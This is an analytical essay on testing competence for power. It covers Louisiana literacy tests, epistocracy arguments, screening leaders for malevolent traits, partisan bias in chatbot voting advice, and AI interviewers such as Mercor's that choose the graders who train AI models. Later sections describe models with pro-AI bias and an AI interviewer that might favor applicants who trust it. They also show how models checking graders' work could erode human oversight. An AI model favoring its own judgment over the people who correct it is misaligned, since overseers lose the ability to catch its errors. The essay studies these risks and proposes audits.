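The district court found two faults in Louisiana's interpretation test. First, it was a poor measure of fitness to vote, because being able to explain how the state divides its taxes on sulfur has almost no bearing on whether a person can choose a governor. The state also seemed to care little whether voters were educated, since it had let illiterate people vote until 1960 and still had 37,365 of them on its rolls in 1962. Second, the registrar had "raw power" to pass or fail anyone, and often had an interest in the result.

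Either fault can exist without the other. If an honest registrar had asked everyone about sulfur taxes, no group would have faced a harder question, but mostly people who knew tax law would have qualified to vote. If a segregationist had given an excellent civics exam and marked it alone, the results would have been worthless because he could have failed anyone he wanted to exclude.

An honest examiner also needs protection from people with an interest in the result. In Webster Parish, the registrar applied the same standard to Black and white applicants, and Black registration rose from zero to nearly 2,000 by the mid-1950s. The Citizens' Council tried to have her removed. She kept her post, but in April 1963 her office was still giving some applicants the interpretation test. She explained that it was "still on the books".

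Even an accurate, honestly marked reading test would not have made the electorate representative, because it would have reflected unequal schooling. Before the Civil War, most slave states had made it a crime to teach Black people to read, and afterward they put Black students in separate, worse schools. The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld evenly applied literacy tests in 1959, and Congress did not ban them permanently nationwide until 1975.

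### The argument for epistocracy

An epistocracy gives more political power to citizens judged more competent. Its best-known living advocate is the American philosopher Jason Brennan, who argued for it in *Against Democracy* (2016).

Brennan argues that citizens have a right to a competent electorate, just as defendants have a right to a competent jury. If jurors convicted a defendant after ignoring the evidence, or because they disliked the defendant's religion, most people would say that the state had no right to enforce the verdict. Voters also make decisions that can deprive people of their money, freedom or lives, and the people affected can't opt out. Surveys have found for decades that many voters don't know basic facts about their government. A single vote almost never changes the result, so voters have little reason to learn more.

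Brennan treats democracy as a tool that we should keep only if nothing else works better. The alternatives include an exam for voters, extra votes for people who pass one, and a council whose members have passed a hard exam and can veto laws but not make them. In another version, everybody votes and takes a short quiz, and statisticians estimate how the same public would have voted if it had been well informed.

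The jury analogy captures the harm that careless decisions do, but courts remove jurors who have a stake in the verdict, while voters have a stake in almost everything the government does. Part of a voter's job is to report how policies affect them, and a person who fails a civics quiz may still know that the local hospital has closed.

David Estlund, the philosopher who coined the word "epistocracy", accepts that some people know more about politics than others but denies that this gives them authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he answers the would-be expert, in effect, "You may be right, but who made you boss?" Estlund holds that a state may force people to obey only if its justification is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people will disagree about any ranking of who is wise enough to rule, so no such ranking can meet this standard, and an equal vote doesn't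 require one.

Estlund also objects, independently of his theory of authority, that people who do well on political exams tend to be richer and better educated, and may share blind spots that do more harm than their extra knowledge does good. Statisticians can reweight for income or race, but they can't correct for a bias that nobody has noticed. Brennan replies that poor and badly informed voters may not know which policies would help them, so counting their votes equally may not protect them. That is possible, but the voters of the 21 Louisiana parishes show how badly a group can fare when officials don't need its votes.

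Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, also argues that once we know what political competence is, we find no way to identify the people who have it, because it requires moral motivation. A steel company's owner may understand exactly how a tariff would hurt everyone else and vote for it anyway. If an exam asked what a fair-minded voter would do, the owner would answer correctly, because knowing the right answer is different from acting on it. Kogelmann cites research by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, who found that professors of ethics behave no better overall than other professors.

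How much this matters depends on how selfish voters are. Kogelmann also cites a 1979 study by Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet, who found that Americans' votes for Congress depended more on their view of the national economy than on their own finances. If most voters mean well, an exam that measures only knowledge could still improve the electorate. But it would also increase the voting share of any well-informed minority that votes for its own benefit.

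In *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem* (2026), Goldstein objects to Brennan's veto council even if its members are competent. The argument builds on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who explain why elites gave poor people the vote. An elite that fears revolution can promise to share its wealth, but it can break the promise once the danger passes. Giving everyone the vote makes the promise believable, because the majority can then enforce it. A council whose members want different things from the typical voter takes away some of the majority's power to do so.

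In an invented example, laws sharing wealth are worth 100 to the poor if they take effect and 20 if the council blocks them, and revolution is worth 70. If the council blocks a quarter of these laws, the poor can expect 80 and have no reason to revolt. If it blocks half, they can expect 60, so they do better by revolting. The threshold is 37.5%. If revolution were worth 85, the threshold would fall to 18.75%.

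Goldstein proves that a veto narrows the conditions under which democratic institutions prevent revolution, but doesn't show by how much, or whether democracy's own commitment problems are worse. The argument also seems to apply to courts that strike down laws, yet many countries with such courts are stable. However, judges have to base a veto on a constitution, while Brennan's council would only need to find a law incompetent.

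### What an impartial AI examiner would change

Thomas Kernan, a delegate to Louisiana's 1898 convention, opposed an interpretation test because it would be unsafe "as long as registration officers are mere men". The convention chose the grandfather clause instead. An AI examiner could ask everyone equally hard questions, apply one standard to the answers and record each decision. It would also be cheap enough to let people retake the exam every month. Together, these features would largely prevent arbitrary decisions by registrars.

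The people who choose an AI examiner would still have an interest in the results. Someone has to pick the model, write its instructions and decide who takes the exam. Louisiana's 1962 multiple-choice test was marked impartially, but it would still have preserved the effects of earlier discrimination. If a single AI examined the whole country, a biased instruction would also affect every applicant, rather than only those in one parish, as with a biased official.

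Estlund's main objection still applies in full, since it grants that the experts are right. An AI could make agreement harder, because citizens would have to accept both the ranking and the company that built the AI. The version with a quiz and a statistical estimate does better on this point, since nobody loses the vote. But people would have to obey a government that nobody had exactly voted for, based on a calculation few of them could check.

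An AI might make some progress on Kogelmann's problem by examining people's behavior instead of their exam answers. To judge their motives, it would need access to their messages, purchases and donations, and a state that collected these records before letting people vote would gain a new way to intimidate them. The AI would also need a standard for moral voting. Two sincere people can disagree about whether a vote to cut foreign aid is selfish, and the evaluator's values would determine which of them counts as competent.

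Goldstein's objection concerns what the council wants, not how its members were chosen, so impartial marking does not answer it. An AI could pick a council whose views match the public's, which would reduce the conflict. But the exam would then have much less influence, because many high scorers would be replaced by people with more typical views.

### Screening leaders for malevolent traits

Testing leaders instead of voters avoids some of these objections. Nobody has a right to be president in the way citizens have a right to vote, and many countries already set conditions for high office, such as a minimum age. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) proposes screening for dangerous personality traits in candidates for such posts, including heads of government and chief executives.

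They use "malevolence" to mean high levels of at least some of four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is manipulating others for one's own ends, narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness, and sadism is pleasure in causing pain. Most people have slight tendencies of this kind, so any line between malevolent people and everyone else is partly arbitrary.

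The argument begins with Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who seem to have had these traits and were responsible for some of the worst atrocities in history. People with these traits want power more than others do and may be better at getting it. Advanced AI would make them more dangerous, because a dictator who controlled it might never lose power. Malevolent leaders also tend to take more risks, so they might ignore warning signs while developing such a system.

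Althaus and Baumann caution that political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better than personality does. Historians may also look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good. Althaus and Baumann consider the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as war and corruption, fairly weak, and are only somewhat confident in those links.

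Psychologists usually measure the traits with questionnaires, which a Machiavellian candidate for president won't answer honestly. Althaus and Baumann therefore want "manipulation-proof" measures. In principle, these could use responses that are hard to fake, such as the brain's response to pictures of people in pain, or behavior when candidates don't know that anyone is watching. Later supporters have discussed careful background checks, analysis of a person's writing and genetic scores. They suggest testing politicians, civil servants and staff at AI companies, and using the result either as a strict cut-off or as one piece of information among many. They also suggest starting with small organizations, where mistakes would do less harm.

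None of these methods is ready to decide who may govern. One psychologist, who did doctoral research on this kind of faking, became pessimistic because measures that are harder to game are also much noisier. Supporters reply that imperfect screening is probably better than none, and we can calculate when that's true.

### How many honest candidates a good test would flag

Suppose 1,000 people want high office and 50 of them have a dangerous trait. A test flags 90% of the people with the trait (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those without it (its specificity).

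| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the trait | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Doesn't have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The test flags 45 people correctly and 95 wrongly, so a flagged candidate has only a 32% chance of having the trait, even though the test is "90% accurate". People without the trait are 19 times as common, so wrongly flagging 10% of them produces more flags than correctly flagging 90% of the people who have it. If 20 candidates had the trait instead of 50, which is closer to common estimates of how many people are psychopaths, the test would flag 18 correctly and 98 wrongly.

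The best argument for screening comes from the same table, where the test reduces the share of candidates with the trait from one in 20 overall to one in 172 among those it clears. If a country has plenty of good candidates and a malevolent leader could kill millions, turning away a tenth of the harmless ones may be justified. The case is weaker if the results become public, since 95 innocent people would carry a label that could end their careers.

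A second test for everyone flagged would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. At the same accuracy, it would again flag about 40 of the 45 people flagged correctly and about 10 of the 95 flagged wrongly, so four in five of the remaining flags would be right. But mistakes often have a common cause. For example, someone whose brain responds weakly to pictures of suffering after 20 years as a trauma surgeon might fail both tests.

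The 90% figures are also generous estimates. To measure sensitivity, researchers need people who are known to have the trait, and the easiest to find are in prison or in treatment. Successful politicians who hide the trait well are harder to find and may produce different results. AI scores of leadership simulations have a similar weakness, since nobody has checked them against good independent evidence of how people lead.

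### Coaching and control of the test

Once the test could end a career, consultants would sell ways to pass it. Suppose coaching helps 30 of the 45 people the test would have caught to pass. The test then flags 15 people correctly and 95 wrongly. Of the 890 it clears, 35 have the trait, or about one in 25, which is only slightly better than the one in 20 before testing. Those 35 would also have a certificate of good character to show voters. Coaching would probably appeal most to ambitious people who don't mind deceiving others, so the test might mostly exclude honest candidates who scored badly by chance.

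Keeping the method secret would make coaching harder but would also stop outsiders from finding errors. A better approach might be to publish the method and how often it fails, but draw each candidate's tasks at random from a very large pool. That won't work for a brain scan if people can learn to control the response.

Control of the test is a more serious problem. Louisiana's constitution also required voters to be "of good character", and the Supreme Court found in 1966 that officials could easily abuse such vague moral requirements. A ruling party that controlled a malevolence test could use it to bar its strongest rival, who would find the accusation very hard to disprove. The incumbent with the most to gain from controlling the test might also be malevolent.

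An AI examiner wouldn't solve this problem and could make it worse for some posts. If the official would regulate AI companies, the company that supplies the examiner has an interest in who passes, as Southern registrars often did. A country that still wanted such a test could have several independent laboratories run it, let candidates appeal to a court, and give voters the result as information instead of barring anyone who failed. Voters could then ignore a result they thought was rigged, at the risk of ignoring a correct one.

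### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Voters already use AI to judge candidates. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) describes a survey in which 17.2% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. The AI doesn't certify anyone in this case, and voters still make the decision, but if millions ask the same few models, a small bias could affect many votes.

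In *Use AI This Election*, the American blogger Scott Alexander (2026) recommends using AI to help decide how to vote. Before California's June primary, he told Anthropic's Claude that he was a centrist liberal who wanted more housing, named three writers he liked, and asked it to compare the candidates in each race. Claude also gave him information about a local college tax that few voters would have found themselves. A flooring company that had a contract with the colleges worth about $678,000 had given $75,000 to the "yes" campaign, about half the money the campaign raised.

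Alexander graded the advice on ten races where he had started out unsure. In five, Claude recommended the candidate he eventually chose, in three his second choice, and in two someone he disagreed with but could see the case for. But he had read Claude's answers before voting, so the advice may have influenced the choices he graded it against. He also noticed that Claude treated him almost as a single-issue voter and leaned away from Republicans because he had called himself liberal. A reader who checked one answer reported that it described a candidate as union-backed when she only had a union background.

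He thinks AI helps people who would otherwise spend an hour on research, and that for people who would do none, it beats voting by party or newspaper endorsement. He didn't follow all of Claude's advice. In the race for state schools superintendent, he looked further and voted for someone else. Part of the benefit came from knowing what to check, and a voter who asks only for a name misses that part.

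Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority tested how chatbots answer when asked which party to vote for. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, as Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) report in *Fact check*. In 56% of cases, the chatbots named either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA. Parliament had about 15 parties, so advice that always matched the profile would have named those two about 13% of the time. The PVV's share was 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA's was 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

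One chatbot named the two parties in more than 80% of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' announcement, *AP warns* (2025). The Christian Democrats and several smaller parties almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly. According to International IDEA, an organization that supports democracy, the authority considered the bias clear but not deliberate. The authority's project manager suggested that the models treat the best-known party on each side as a safe choice. That would make them a poor guide for anyone with less common views. The chatbots probably had limited influence on the election result, since D66, a centrist party they seldom named first, won the most votes.

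Newer models have the problem too. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026) describes how Sho Miyazaki and a colleague at Stanford tested models with 36,300 invented voters during Japan's February 2026 election. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, although several other parties held similar positions on the issues tested. The researchers repeated the basic experiment in March with the leading models of four companies and got much the same result.

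The likely cause is which articles the models can access. The Communist Party publishes a free daily newspaper online, while Japan's major newspapers increasingly block AI companies from collecting their articles. When the researchers asked the models to sort websites into news and public relations, the models often classified the party's site as independent journalism. Other parties can respond by writing for the models, much as job applicants repeat the wording of a job advertisement.

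The Dutch authority prefers online tools such as StemWijzer, which asks voters about 30 policies and compares their answers with the parties' positions. People choose the questions, but anyone can see which ones they chose and how the matching works. However, many voters don't understand all the questions and click at random. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University in Germany, found that a chatbot could help by explaining the terms, and that participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy it and feel better informed. A quiz before and after using the chatbot would show whether they had actually learned anything. If they had, the chatbot would have made voters more competent without taking away anyone's vote.

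## AI interviews that choose the experts who train and grade AI

A chatbot's advice on voting, tax or medicine depends partly on the people its developer paid to grade earlier answers. AI interviewers now help choose those people. The best-known company doing this is Mercor, a San Francisco firm founded in 2023 that supplies experts to leading AI laboratories. The standards its contractors write help determine what a model learns to treat as a good answer, even though the contractors hold no public office.

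### From the interview to the training data

Mercor began as a recruiting business and built its AI interviewer for that work. According to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, an AI voice agent reads the applicant's résumé and then holds a 20-minute video interview about their field, with follow-up questions. Applicants can retake the interview up to three times. For some roles, they first do a written exercise judging AI answers. Mercor's staff then review the interview, according to Angelo (2026) in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*

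A pass also counts toward other suitable roles, so a doctor who has shown sound diagnostic reasoning once doesn't have to show it again for the next project. This saves experts time, but a mistaken pass also carries over to every later project that accepts it.

Contractors then teach models, sometimes by comparing two answers to the same question and picking the better one. A laboratory uses many such choices to train a "reward model" that predicts which answer people will prefer, then trains its main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Contractors also write rubrics, which list what an answer should gain or lose points for. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, recorded in October 2025, Mercor's chief executive calls data of this kind the most valuable. A model can attempt a problem many times and learn from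 the score each attempt earns. Another model can use the rubric to score these attempts, so a rubric that a lawyer writes in an afternoon may shape thousands of answers without a lawyer reading them.

Mercor told Angelo that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. They earned an average of $86 an hour, and the company was paying out about $2 million a day. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On Wellfound's *Mercor careers* page, the company says it aims to train models that predict how well people will do a job "better than a human can", but the page gives no measurements of its progress. Foody told the economist Tyler Cowen that AI analysis of interviews would beat human judgment, mostly because human judgment is poor, but that really good predictions might take ten years.

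Some of Mercor's competitors also use AI to select people. Micro1 started with an AI recruiter called Zara and now uses AI interviews to find experts for laboratories. Turing, which used to place programmers with companies, also vets people with AI. Surge AI has more revenue than Mercor and about a million people registered, but Contrary Research notes that it lacks an AI recruiting system like Mercor's. Scale AI, Invisible Technologies and the student recruiting site Handshake sell similar training data. AI selection is therefore one of several ways to find graders, and a laboratory that buys from more than one company gets graders chosen by a mixture of methods.

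### How the selection could feed back

Mercor's business has the parts of a feedback loop, but only some of the links between them are documented.

1. An AI interviewer rates applicants. This is documented.
2. It gives higher ratings to some trait unrelated to competence, such as a confident manner or a liking for AI. This is an inference from studies of other models, such as the interview test in which hedged answers lost about a fifth of their score.
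3. The people who pass write rubrics and rank answers. This is documented.
4. Their rubrics and rankings reflect the trait, and the laboratory's next model absorbs some of it. This is an inference.
5. That model, or one like it, conducts the next round of interviews or checks the graders' work. Foody says that Mercor often has models assess graders' work, but whether a laboratory's new model goes on to interview the graders who train its successor is again an inference.

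None of these accounts of Mercor compares models trained by its contractors with models trained by people chosen another way, so they can't show that its selection changes the models. The closest evidence comes from a study in which people chose the graders. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI screened about 40 contractors, partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' own judgments. Contractors who hadn't been screened liked the resulting model's answers about as much as the screened ones did. This is mildly reassuring, though both groups came from the same suppliers. A direct test would train one copy of a model on the work of graders chosen by an AI interviewer and another on the work of graders chosen by lottery from qualified applicants, then compare the two copies.

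A shorter loop needs no new model. Foody says that models can catch graders who are tired or not trying. But a grader may also disagree with a model because the model is wrong, and laboratories pay experts to find such mistakes. Contrary Research reports that data on graders' performance feed back into the system that matches people to projects. If disagreement with a model counts as poor performance, the system will gradually send the work to people who share the model's mistakes. Mercor could avoid this by having a person examine the disagreements before they affect anyone's record.

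Laboratories also have reasons to resist this kind of drift. Foody wants poets who grade poems to disagree to some extent, because too much consensus would miss unusual cases. He also says that the researchers and product leaders at each laboratory decide what "good looks like", with Mercor as their partner. If so, graders apply a standard that others have largely set. Cowen replied that he doesn't much trust contemporary poets and worries about giving them so much leeway, since the best judges of poetry may be long dead. Any way of choosing living graders has this problem, whether an AI or a committee chooses them.

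### The invented evaluator over four rounds

The invented evaluator from the start of the report scored candidates as C + 0.5V, where C is competence and V is agreement with the evaluator's values, and admitted the top 10%. Now suppose that the recruits help train the next evaluator, and that after each round the weight on V, *b*, rises by 0.2 times the recruits' average V.

The recruits' average V is 1.755*b*/√(1 + *b*²). When *b* is 0.5, this average is 0.785. Adding a fifth of it, 0.157, to *b* gives the next evaluator a weight of about 0.66. The table continues the calculation, and its last column shows the results when an independent check halves *b* after each round, before the recruits' influence is added.

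| Round | *b* without a check | Recruits' average competence | Recruits who lean the evaluator's way | *b* with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.57 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 1.47 | 87% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.34 | 92% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 96% | 0.28 |

Without a check, the fourth evaluator gives more weight to its own values than to competence. Its recruits are still well more competent than the average candidate, but their lead is about a quarter smaller than that of the first round's recruits. Someone who compared each year's recruits only with the previous year's would see a gentle decline.

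With the check, *b* shrinks slowly toward zero. When *b* is small, the check halves it each round and the new recruits then add back about 35% of the old weight, which leaves 85%. A weaker check can fail to eliminate the preference. If the check removed only 20% of *b* each round, the weight would climb from 0.5 and settle at about 1.44.

The figure of 0.2 is a guess, and the true one could be close to zero. Graders who write rubrics for tax returns may pass on nothing that affects how a model judges people. The example also assumes that each round draws a fresh pool of applicants with the same range of views. Applicants who learn what the interviewer rewards would imitate it, making it harder to distinguish people who hold the values it rewards from people who have practiced. The example also keeps the weight on competence fixed. If Mercor's data on performance are accurate, the system should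 get better at recognizing competence with each round, and this beneficial loop could outweigh the harmful one.

For the loop to cause lasting drift, many models must also share a preference that reappears in each generation. If graders favored caution in one round and boldness in the next, their influence would partly cancel out.

### Do models lean toward AI itself?

A preference for AI would be a worrying bias in an AI interviewer, because it could favor experts who think well of AI and might be slower to notice its mistakes. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) looked for such a preference in 11 models in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*. They first posted the paper in January 2026 and later revised it with newer models.

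They first asked the models for advice on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. Each model answered 100 questions, giving five ranked suggestions for each. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. This alone doesn't prove bias, since AI may have been good advice. The questions also asked for the current "top" or "most promising" options, which encourages fashionable answers.

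In the second experiment, the models estimated salaries for 2,004 American jobs whose actual pay was known. Half were AI jobs, which Trabelsi and colleagues had matched to the others by occupation, state, industry and other details. The models overestimated AI salaries by 11.0% on average and the others by 3.5%. When the researchers swapped only the titles within matched pairs, an AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. In the third experiment, the models overestimated the number of degrees and certificates awarded by AI programs about 28% more than they did for similar computing programs. All 11 models showed this bias toward AI in the second and third experiments.

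Trabelsi and colleagues provide good evidence that models overrate AI as a field, but they didn't have models rate people, let alone people who would oversee AI. A model could overestimate the pay of AI engineers and still give a fair interview to someone who distrusts chatbots. The paper also cites Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), who found that models' biases toward algorithms and human experts were inconsistent.

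Researchers could run the missing experiment cheaply by writing pairs of interview transcripts with the same professional content, in which one applicant says AI usually gets these cases right and the other says it often makes a particular error. If an AI interviewer scored the first applicant higher even when the error was real, it would be rejecting people who could correct it. Applicants who secretly read out a chatbot's answers pose a related problem, since an AI interviewer's self-preference could raise their scores. Foody says people used to fool Mercor this way but the company has become good at spotting them. Mercor has also begun to let applicants use AI openly in some tests, to see what they can do with it.

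### How well models judge safety research

Some graders and overseers must judge work whose quality won't be clear for years, and much AI safety research is like this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to research questions that the team had mostly derived from real human-written proposals. Safety researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that researchers from outside the discussion would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

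The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and Baig and colleagues found that only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

The models' errors may come partly from giving too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question it was given. Baig and colleagues found some evidence of this in pairs where both proposals answered the same research question. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it chose correctly in only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Experienced researchers may forgive a proposal that strays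 from the question if it would teach them more. The models' emphasis on answering the question resembles the AI screeners' preference for cover letters that echo the job advertisement.

The researchers had an advantage over the models because they discussed their judgments before settling on them, while each model worked alone. A reader pointed this out in the comments on *TASTE* at LessWrong, an online forum, and one of the paper's authors agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed with each other about 53% of the time, barely above chance. *TASTE* therefore measures whether models agree with judgments that experts reached together and felt sure of, and nobody yet knows whether those judgments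 are right about which research is better.

Models do much better when an experiment can show whether they are right. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

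Choosing an overseer is more like judging a proposal than running an experiment. An AI interviewer can check whether an accountant knows the rules on depreciation, but it is harder to score in 20 minutes whether that accountant will object when a model gives a plausible but misleading answer, and keep objecting after a manager disagrees. *TASTE* didn't test judgments about people, so it gives only a reason to check whether an AI interviewer can make this judgment before relying on it.

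### When institutions no longer need people

Suppose that the graders' influence does shrink. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why it might be hard to win back. (Kulveit also worked on the study which found that models prefer AI-written text.)

They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work more cheaply, competition pushes each company and government to use it, even if they'd all prefer a slower change. People can still vote or complain, but they can no longer back this up by withholding something the institution needs. Losses of influence in one area then spread to others, as when companies that no longer depend on workers spend their profits on changing the law. This can happen without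 any AI system rebelling or seeking power.

Graders have some of this leverage today. If a laboratory needs 200 cardiologists and most of them say that a rubric rewards dangerous advice, it has a strong reason to listen. That reason weakens if an AI interviewer can find 200 more within days. If models then check the graders' work and later write the rubrics, the laboratory may hardly need the cardiologists. It might still employ just as many and truthfully say that human experts grade its models, even though those experts could no longer change much. Contrary Research lists the possibility that models will learn from data they generate themselves as a long-term threat to Mercor's business, but this would matter a good deal more for human influence over AI.

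Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2025 that this kind of failure is unlikely if developers can, at little extra cost, make each AI system do what they intend, because people with reliable AI advisers would notice that they were losing influence and could act in time. He has also proposed giving each ordinary person a loyal AI representative, so that people could defend their interests even if nobody needed their labor. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that well-behaved individual systems are enough, because an AI loyal to a company will help it compete, and competition drives the loss of human influence.

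Greenblatt's objection has force for the economy as a whole. It is weaker for choosing overseers, because they are the people who would have to find out whether the AI advisers are reliable. If an unreliable system helped choose them, their approval is weaker evidence about that system's reliability.

Kulveit's argument also has a gap on oversight, because many checks work even when the institution doesn't need the person doing the checking. A company seldom wants a tax inspector, but the law gives the inspector power anyway. A legal right to see a model's training data or stop its release could protect overseers whose labor had lost its value, as long as the government enforcing it remained answerable to people.

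### Graders from outside the usual circles

Laboratories that gave up AI interviews would still need graders, and might find many of them through people they know. Cowen told Foody that some of his friends expect mentors and nepotism to become important again. Once every applicant has a perfect cover letter and has rehearsed the interview with an AI, employers may rely on whether someone they trust knows the applicant or the applicant's family.

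Foody thinks this will happen in some industries. He hopes models will instead compare references with later performance reviews to learn which references deserve weight, even if that means counting a family connection against an applicant. He thinks interviewers too often judge whether they'd enjoy an applicant's company instead of testing the applicant's work. He admits he has marked people down for seeming awkward, only to see them do the job superbly.

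Friends and former colleagues of a laboratory's staff are likely to have gone to the same universities and to share the staff's opinions about AI, so hiring through personal networks also favors certain values. An AI interviewer can interview a tax lawyer in Ohio or a nurse in Manila whom nobody at the laboratory has met. The trial in the Philippines gives some support for using AI interviews, because they led to more hires, who were no less productive, though people made the hiring decisions. For choosing graders, the written exercise that Mercor uses for some roles also looks more promising than conversation, since applicants do a small piece of the actual job.

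An advantage of recruiting through networks is that they differ between laboratories. One laboratory's acquaintances may be enthusiasts and another's may be worriers, while a single interviewing system that serves every big laboratory would bias all their selections in the same direction. Foody would like a single service where every worker applies and every company hires. It might match people to jobs better than today's scattered market does, but rejected applicants would have nowhere else to apply, and laboratories would have no differently chosen group to compare their graders against.

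### Comparing the safeguards

European law will require employers to assign oversight of high-risk AI to competent people, but an employer can't confirm their competence by asking the system those people oversee. Three safeguards with different purposes could help.

The simplest remedy is to have a separate body choose some of the graders. A medical association could nominate doctors, or a laboratory could hire through a company that uses human interviewers. In the invented example, suppose that half of each round's graders come from such a source and lean neither way on average. This halves the group's average V, and *b* reaches 0.76 in the fourth round instead of 1.08, so the drift slows but doesn't stop. The remedy also fails if the separate body buys the same AI interviewer to save time, and professional bodies have preferences of their own. Its main benefit may be a second group of graders,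 whose disagreements with the first are worth investigating.

Random admission gives trial work to a random sample of the applicants the evaluator rejected. It directly addresses the problem of selective labels, because it shows how well rejected people would have done. In the first round of the invented example, about 3.5% of rejected applicants are in the most competent tenth of all candidates, so a company that admitted 300 rejected applicants at random would expect to find about ten such people. If the company also measured these people's values, it would find that nearly all of them leaned away from the evaluator's values. That pattern would show more clearly than any study of successful applicants what the evaluator was penalizing.

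This test is unusually safe and cheap to run on graders. A randomly chosen surgeon could harm patients, but a laboratory can keep a grader's rubrics out of training until someone has checked them. At Mercor's average rate, hiring 300 people for ten hours each would cost about $258,000, roughly an eighth of what the company pays out in a day. Drawing more heavily from just below the cut-off would find more good graders for the same money. But the draw should include some people with very low scores, because an evaluator that heavily penalizes a trait may put able people near the bottom.

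Both safeguards need a way to tell good graders from bad ones, which an audit can provide. The auditor gives graders AI answers with faults established by evidence the evaluator didn't produce, such as a program crash, a biopsy that contradicted a diagnosis, or a court ruling issued after the model's training ended. Graders who find more of these faults are better at the job, whether or not they agree with the model. The audit can't rely on ratings from the model, from graders who passed the same interview, or from a manager who has seen the interview score, because each may share the evaluator's preferences.

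An audit of this kind can check a cardiologist or a programmer fairly well, but it works badly for poetry, ethics and research proposals, where no later result shows which grader was right. In those fields, a laboratory could follow the procedure in *TASTE* and have graders discuss their disagreements before scoring again, as long as the AI chose some of the graders and a separate body chose the others. If the two groups still disagree after talking, the laboratory knows that its choice of graders affects what its model will learn, and it can decide openly which view to teach.

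Mercor could run most of these tests itself, but it has little commercial reason to publish a finding that its interviewer rejects good people. The laboratories are better placed to require the tests, since they pay for the work and could make random admission a condition of the contract. They could also share the results, because a fault in an interviewer that several of them use would affect all their models.
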